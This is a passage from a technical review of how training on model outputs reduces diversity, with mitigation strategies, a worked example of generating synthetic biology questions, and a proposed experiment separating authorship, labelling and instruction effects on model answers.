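A simple calculation shows why it helps to keep old data. Say a rare idea has a share p in the original data, and each model reproduces it at only 90% of its share in the training data. If a fraction λ of the next training set comes from the model and the rest from the original data, the idea's share x changes to

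xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)p + 0.9λxₜ

With only model outputs (λ = 1), the share falls towards zero. With 10% original data, it settles at about 53% of p. If the developer instead keeps the original data and adds an equally large set of outputs every round, the share falls ever more slowly:

| Training data | Share left after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest outputs only | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10% original, 90% newest outputs | 58% | 53% |
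| Original data and all outputs so far | 81% | 70% |

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, describe a fourth approach, in which developers keep all their data but train on a sample of fixed size. They consider this approach the most realistic. They also cite studies in which keeping the original data limited how large the errors became. This is consistent with Briesch and colleagues, because a model's errors can stay limited while its outputs become less varied.

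### One model's outputs or several

Training on outputs from several models could slow the loss of diversity if one model still produces what another has dropped. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in a single round, on answers to about 15,000 questions. The answers came from a Llama model of the same size, from that model and three others of similar size, or from people.

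The table gives two measures. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts human-written answers, so lower is better. Word variety shows how little the trained model's own answers overlap in wording, on a scale up to 100:

| Training answers | Perplexity, 8B | Word variety, 8B | Perplexity, 70B | Word variety, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 55.1 | 5.94 | 58.4 |
| Llama only | 11.04 | 53.7 | 5.86 | 55.1 |
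| Four models | 6.88 | 53.0 | 4.42 | 58.9 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 3.68 | 61.5 |

Models trained on several sources predicted human text better than models trained on Llama's answers alone. Training on several sources increased word variety in the larger model's own answers but slightly reduced it in the smaller model's. Diversity in meaning did not differ significantly.

When Schaffelder and Gatt used a single source, it was always a Llama model. They did not test answers from only one other model, such as Qwen, so the benefit could come from using several sources or just from using text that Llama had not written.

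Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the training for ten rounds with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. The models in a group started as identical copies but trained on different parts of the data. After each round, the researchers pooled and shuffled all the outputs and divided them among the models. Over the first two or three rounds, a single model predicted human text best. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best, and with larger models and more data, the best group size was 16.

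The total amount of data was fixed, so each model in a larger group trained on less of it. Hodel and West acknowledge that training on less data can itself help once the data have deteriorated. They found that groups stay accurate for longer, but did not measure whether their outputs also stay more varied.

Sharing outputs can also make models more alike. Vu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different subjects and then had them exchange outputs for 15 rounds. When half the new training data came from shared outputs, the models improved on one another's subjects, but their performance also converged, much as models X and Y did in the earlier example.

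An experiment with image models suggests that the effect of training on another model's outputs depends on whether that model is also being retrained. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) retrained Stable Diffusion on its own images for ten rounds. By the end, its images scored 253 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. Adding images from Flux.1, a second model that was not retrained, improved the score to 194. When Stable Diffusion and a captioning model were retrained on each other's outputs, the score worsened to 313.

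A model that never retrains keeps what it learned from human data, so its outputs work much like original data. If two models retrain on each other's outputs, each can pick up the other's mistakes and lose information the other has lost.

### A worked example

Suppose a team needs 5,000 biology exam questions to train a small model and has 300 written by teachers. The team sets aside 100 of these as a test and never shows them to the model that generates the new questions. It then divides the syllabus into 50 topics and aims for 100 questions on each. The fixed list avoids the problem of 707 category names and spreads the questions out in the same way as Ibrahim and colleagues' planned directions.

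In each call, the team requests five questions on one topic. The prompt includes two questions written by teachers to show the format, and the team picks a different pair for each call so that the outputs don't all imitate the same examples. The team also lists short titles of the questions already accepted on that topic, such as "why heat stops enzymes working", and requests questions that test something else. Calls on the same topic have to run one after another, but the 50 topics can run in parallel.

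To limit copying, the team keeps the full text of earlier questions out of the prompt and starts a new chat for each call. If a base model writes rough drafts, each call to improve a draft contains only that draft.

Software outside the prompt then removes duplicate questions. To set the similarity threshold, the team reads about 100 pairs of questions with scores around 0.85, an arbitrary starting point, and picks the score at which most pairs begin to test the same thing.

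One call per topic gives a batch of 250 questions. For each batch, the team records:

- the share of questions that the filter rejects
- the number of facts or skills that the batch tests for the first time
- the average similarity according to an encoder that the filter does not use
- the share of correct answers in a random sample that a biologist checks

Counting distinct questions can miss a loss of diversity. When Briesch and colleagues trained a model in a loop without real data, the number of distinct expressions stayed stable for about ten generations while the distance between them fell steeply. The biologist's check matters because errors can look like variety. When Hu and colleagues retrained a captioning model on its own captions, its vocabulary grew while its grammar got worse.

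A team can run a pilot to estimate how many different questions a topic is likely to yield. The team generates 100 questions independently and counts those that test something no other question in the sample does. That count divided by 100 is roughly the chance that the next independent question will be new (the Good–Turing estimate). If the count is 30, about 70% of further independent questions would repeat an idea, and the list of titles is worth using. If it is 95, the team can leave out the list and remove the duplicates afterwards.

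The team stops working on a topic when two calls in a row each yield no more than one acceptable question. The cost of generating questions is unlikely to be the limit. Lingo and Chhajer paid about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 ideas. At that rate, 25,000 candidates would cost about $14, and 5,000 would remain even if the filter rejected four out of five. The biologist's time would cost far more. If a topic runs out early, the team can split it into narrower ones or ask teachers for more questions. It can also try a looser filter, but should keep the result only if the trained model does better on the 100 test questions.

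The remaining 200 teachers' questions go into every training set. If the team later uses the trained model to write more questions, it adds them to the existing data instead of replacing any. After each round of training, the team samples the new model independently on the same requests and compares the variety of its answers with that of the previous round's. If variety falls twice in a row, the team stops training on the model's own outputs, even if the test score is still rising.

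## A test that separates authorship, label and instruction

A team that shows a model earlier answers can take them from the same model or a different one. The experiments so far give little guidance on which to use, because those that changed the author or the label usually changed something else too. Nam and colleagues' user-suggestion condition, for example, changed the speaker, the wording and the number of copies at once. A direct test has to vary authorship and keep everything else the same.

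### Crossing the three factors

Suppose that models X and Y have each answered a set of open-ended requests many times. The researchers show X one of these answers, repeat the request and collect new answers. They vary three factors:

- the true author of the text: X or Y
- the stated author: "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this"
- the instruction: answer the request, or give an answer that differs from the text above

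The test uses every combination of authorship, label and instruction, which makes eight conditions. Half of the labels are false, so the researchers can compare the same text under both labels, and texts by both authors under the same label.

The neutral instruction must not hint at novelty, unlike the one Ibrahim and colleagues used. They also changed their divergent instruction when an earlier answer was shown. Instead of standing out among possible answers, the model had to differ from the ones shown. In the crossed test, each instruction should keep the same wording in all conditions that show a text.

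A version without any label would show whether attributing the earlier answers to "you" makes the new ones more similar to them, or attributing them to "another model" makes the new ones less similar. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that removing such labels from debate transcripts made models less likely to favour an answer because of who had given it.

A one-sentence label may be too weak to have an effect. In a pilot for *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), two models accepted 44.3% of good corrections to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of those to a draft by "another AI model". But a label can also have a large effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see it. This tendency disappeared when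 the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

Putting the text in the model's own chat turn is a stronger signal, but it can also change the task. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed errors in their own output that they caught when the same errors came from outside. Adding "Wait" after the error helped them correct it, so they may have missed errors partly because they were continuing a text instead of responding to one. It would be safest to keep the text in one place and change only the label, then repeat the test with chat turns.

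### Controls and matching

Three further conditions help to explain any effect:

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No text | The total effect of showing an answer |
| Unrelated text of equal length | The effect of a longer context |
| A person's answer to the same request | Any special effect of model-written text |

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. In 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each reply, the gain was 0.068, so a shorter history does not explain the improvement. For open-ended writing, ordinary prose on another subject would be a more natural length control than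 repeating "Acknowledged".

X's and Y's texts must also match in length, quality and distance from X's usual answers. A longer text gives the model more to copy, and the model may follow a good text more closely than a poor one. Distance matters because X's own answers are usually close to what it would write next. In the urn example, a rare answer makes a model more varied whoever wrote it. The researchers can measure distance by comparing each text with 50 independent answers from X.

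G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer another reason to match on distance. They added single tokens to a context and found that the less expected the token was, the higher the entropy of the model's next prediction. A model's own text contains fewer tokens that it finds unexpected, so that text could have a distinctive effect even if the model did not recognise it as its own.

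Matching the texts on how typical they are lets the experiment measure whether authorship itself has an effect. Without matching, the experiment measures what happens when a team replaces X's typical answers with Y's. That result is useful because teams often face this choice in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

Style is harder to match. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over a conversation after another had written the first four replies. The new model's replies moved towards the earlier model's style, though they copied few of its phrases. Paraphrasing the history with a third model removed much of this shift, and rewriting it in a third model's style moved the replies towards that style instead. The crossed test could include paraphrases of both X's and Y's texts to see how much of the authorship effect depends on style. The paraphrases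 would need checking, because two human annotators found that 6–18% of Tian's had lost important content.

The choice of Y could also affect the result. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Some models influenced their partners much more than others did. Claude Haiku had a strong influence, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The test therefore needs several models, each used as both X and Y.

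Finally, every condition should show the same number of copies, preferably one. Nam and colleagues found that five copies of an answer narrowed Claude's and Gemini's later answers far more than two did. If X's text appeared five times and Y's only once, the effect of repetition would look like an effect of authorship.

### Runs as the unit of analysis

All new answers that follow the same earlier text form one run, and X should write each of them in a separate call. If X wrote ten answers in one chat, the context would contain its own work from the second answer onwards in every condition, which would make the conditions with different authors more alike.

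Answers in a run are not independent evidence. If m answers from each run have scores that correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

total number of answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 runs of 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers in the same run, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about a quarter of its proper width.

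Ibrahim and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual answers. In the version with shared anchors, all 150 answers to a request followed the same three texts, so the intervals do not show how much the result would change with three different texts. Resampling whole runs would include that uncertainty.

The test should report diversity within runs and between runs separately, because copying makes the outputs within each run more alike but can leave the runs different from one another. How different the runs stay depends on how varied the earlier texts are, so the selected texts by X should, as a group, be as varied as those by Y. Outputs generated without any earlier text share no history, so one baseline serves for both measures.

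Kong and colleagues reported the two measures separately in their study of long conversations. In one experiment, training a model for diversity significantly increased the distance between runs, but only because each run degenerated into different nonsense. Their average standard error for between-run diversity fell from 0.066 with three runs to 0.033 with six. Even with six runs, a modest effect of authorship could go undetected.

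### Scoring a whole set of answers

Average similarity between pairs can miss a pattern that all the answers share, and it can count nonsense as variety. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a measure that addresses both problems. A base model reads the answers one after another. If they share a pattern, the earlier answers make the later ones easier to predict. The surprise per byte of the k-th answer, rₖ, is

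aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | request, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (length of rₖ in bytes)

The researchers average this over many random orders of the answers. The last value, aₙ, measures how much surprise remains once the model has seen all the others. Random characters would stay surprising too, so the score also includes a coherence term, C:

C = 2^(−h), where h is the average surprise per byte of the answers when the model reads each one alone

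D = C × aₙ

These invented figures show how the score works:

| Ten answers | h | C | aₙ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and varied | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| One idea repeated | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Random characters | 6.0 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 0.09 |

Khoriaty and colleagues tested D on sets of human-written answers already labelled as high or low in diversity. D separated the two groups with 84.6% accuracy on the task where it performed best, compared with 89.7% for a measure based on sentence embeddings. D fell from 0.481 to 0.281 during post-training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

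The score depends on the model that reads the answers. With Qwen2.5-3B, a set of scrambled answers scored 0.29, while a coherent set with several ideas scored only 0.19. Answer length also affects the score, so the researchers cut all answers to each request to the same length. This left some answers too short to use, so they excluded 111 of the 300 requests.

In the crossed test, D would measure within-run diversity when applied to all the answers in one run, and between-run diversity when applied to one answer from each run. The scoring model should be unrelated to X and Y, since it might predict a related model's text more easily. Because of its weaknesses, D is better as a check on embedding similarity than as a replacement for it.

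### An invented example

The following figures are invented. They give the average within-run similarity of X's new answers under the neutral instruction:

| Text shown | Labelled as X's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by X | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Written by Y | 0.70 | 0.68 |

With no text, the similarity is 0.60. The three effects are:

- authorship: (0.75 + 0.73)/2 − (0.70 + 0.68)/2 = 0.05
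- label: (0.75 + 0.70)/2 − (0.73 + 0.68)/2 = 0.02
- showing any answer: (0.75 + 0.73 + 0.70 + 0.68)/4 − 0.60 = 0.115

Showing an answer matters more than who wrote it, and the label matters least. If every label were truthful, the researchers would compare 0.75 with 0.68 and could not tell that 0.02 of the 0.07 difference came from the label. The label adds 0.02 whoever wrote the text, so authorship and label do not interact here. They might interact under the instruction to differ, so the researchers should calculate the effects separately for each instruction.

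The label effect would be harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

n = (2.8 × σ / effect)²

runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation of the run averages. If σ is 0.08, about 20 runs are enough for the authorship effect, but the label effect requires about 125.

A difference in quality could produce exactly the same table. Suppose X's texts score 4 out of 5 for quality and Y's score 3, and authorship has no effect at all. The similarity of the new answers is

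0.53 + 0.05 × quality + 0.02 if the label says "you"

This gives 0.75 and 0.73 for X's texts and 0.70 and 0.68 for Y's. The apparent authorship effect of 0.05 comes entirely from the one-point difference in quality.

If we reverse the roles and Y follows the same rule, its new answers are 0.05 less alike after its own texts than after X's, because its own texts are worse. Averaging the two directions then gives zero, whereas it would give 0.05 if authorship added 0.05 in each. Averaging does not solve the problem of distance, though, because each model's own texts are closer to its usual answers than the other model's texts are.

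Matching texts on rated quality can also leave a gap in true quality if the ratings are noisy. Suppose the researchers choose only texts rated 3.5, and half the variation in ratings is error. X's selected texts would then have an average true quality of about 3.75, and Y's about 3.25, because a text's true quality tends to be closer to its author's average than its rating is. This half-point gap would create a false authorship effect of 0.025. The researchers could detect the gap by having new judges rate the selected texts.

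### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have crossed all three factors and measured the variety of the new answers. Several have tested parts of the design:

| Study | True author | Stated author | Request to differ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Varied | Varied | No | Ratings |
| G. and Lindsey | Varied | Implied by the chat turn | No | Certainty about the next token |
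| Tian | Varied | Always the model's own turn | No | Resemblance to the earlier author |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Always the same model | Varied along with the number of texts | Yes | Variety |

Chae and colleagues came closest to fully crossing author and label. They paired selections that a judge had previously rated within 0.25 points of each other overall and within one point on each criterion. They measured ratings rather than new text, and the label's effect on those ratings did not depend significantly on who had made the selection.

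G. and Lindsey found that authorship and placement both affected the entropy of a model's predictions. Llama 3.1 70B was given answers that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts, placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without chat formatting. Its predictions had the lowest entropy for its own text in all three formats, and placing text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further. When the researchers repeated the comparison with five models, each model's predictions were most certain for its own text. This difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, so a crossed test using only small models might miss an effect of authorship.

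Their result suggests that a model's own text could narrow its later answers more than another model's text does. However, low entropy at each token does not mean separate answers are alike. A model might choose at random between writing about a river and writing about a thief, then be almost certain of every word that follows. The texts also differed in how surprising they were to the model reading them, and the researchers believe this explains part of the effect.

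Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment would be a good starting point for the full test because it already has independent answers from three models to the same prompts. Researchers could exchange matched answers between the models, show one answer per call, swap the labels, and add a neutral instruction that doesn't mention novelty.
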